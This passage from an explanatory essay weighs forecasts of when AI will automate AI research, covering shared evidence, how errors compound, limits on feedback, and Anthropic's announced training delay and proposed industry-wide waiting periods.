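For the last method, the group ran its existing model with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In these runs, AI typically had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September and then improved quickly. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates were later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

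Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but this is weaker support for 2027 than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Several use METR's estimate and others use figures from Anthropic's staff, so an error in either would affect more than one row. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, independently extended Anthropic's automation figures and found that AI might do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. Because he used the same data, his result does little more than confirm the arithmetic.

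A surprising measurement is also more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose there was only a 4% chance of such a large effect, and that an investigation like METR's would report one half of the time when it was real and one time in ten when it was not. The report would then raise the chance from 4% to about 17%. The last method keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, which in effect raises the chance to 100%. However, the group suspected that its model had been wrong and looked for the reasons, so the 4% probably deserved less trust than this calculation gives it. The group also used its judgment to combine the methods rather than simply adopting the earliest date.

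Small errors in the recent figures also cause large errors in a forecast for a year later. If the AI-driven speed-up went from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three and a third months. Another year of growth at that rate would make progress almost ten times as fast as it was before AI helped. If the May figure was actually 1.4, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about three.

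The group's dates have moved by years within months. Kokotajlo's went from 2027 to about 2030 and back, though not always for the same event. He changed them in response to evidence, as a forecaster should, but anyone who had planned around one of the group's dates would have had to change the plan by as much. None of these dates was for superintelligence, whose arrival requires further steps after an SAR and depends on how strong the feedback turns out to be.

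### What could weaken the feedback

Part of the recent speed-up may be temporary. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a sizeable share of their compute. Its median forecast for AGI was still only about three years away. Its explanation agrees with Ord's argument about cost. Anthropic's three unreleased models are evidence against it, since the company's progress had not slowed by October, but the slowdown could still come in 2027.

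Training time also limits the speed-up, because better software helps with research only after a company has used it to train a new model. Lifland and his colleagues added this delay to their model in August, which made very fast acceleration less likely. If a large training run lasts three months and the company needs the result before taking the next step, it can take at most four such steps a year, however clever its AI researchers are. The company could shorten the runs, but it would then have to find ways to train an equally good model with less computation.

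Success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the rest of research. An AI researcher also has to decide which problem is worth months of computing time, and may not learn for a long time whether the choice was good. METR's staff had found no use for the tests that models designed in its newest set of tasks, and Naam's figures suggest that agents are much less reliable in daily work at OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. If AI gets better at programming but not at this kind of judgment, the work left to people will limit how much research speeds up, as in the ten-week project.

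None of this contradicts METR's estimate. A company could double its speed by automating the easier half of its research and then find the other half much harder, in which case AI's contribution should soon level off. It could also find that work it thought required judgment was easier for AI to learn than expected, as happened with Go. Anthropic's next few models should then arrive faster than the last few and do more of the research without help.

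A twofold speed-up from AI that mostly assists people is the kind of intermediate stage Christiano predicted in 2018, but the stage may be short. If the part of the speed-up due to AI doubles every few months, outsiders who rely on yearly reports may miss most of it.

### Dates that depend on decisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which its members hope will not happen. In the same article in which they predicted an SAR in 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to make such a system safe. If governments took their advice, no SAR would arrive in 2027, but the forecast would not have been wrong, since it applies only if there is no slowdown.

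On 12 September 2026, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could keep up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Whenever a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, although safety research was exempt. Amodei wanted Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might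 soon be able to.

Critics doubted that the delay meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check when training began, and that the company itself decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and it released two new models in November. Still, Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

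A delay at one company postpones the first SAR only until a competitor builds one. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would postpone it by six weeks, but a six-month delay would postpone it by only three months, because the next company would get there first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Google did not appear to be slowing down. It had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October.

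A waiting period for everyone could have a much larger effect, as the simple feedback model shows. In the accelerating case, r is 2 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year. Without a wait, the first ten doublings take about 40 months and the next ten take five or six weeks. If each doubling requires a new model and the law imposes a three-month wait after each one, the first ten take about 70 months and the next ten take 31 months. In the fading case, the same rule would extend the first three doublings only from 84 months to 93.

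The rule would therefore change the date most if the feedback is strong, which is when a forecaster would otherwise predict superintelligence soonest. The example assumes that nobody breaks the rule and that researchers make no progress with older models while they wait. Both assumptions are optimistic, and a law passed by Congress would not bind companies in China. Anyone who gives a date based on a strong feedback loop has to estimate how likely such a law is and how many countries would follow it, and the benchmark scores don't help with either estimate.
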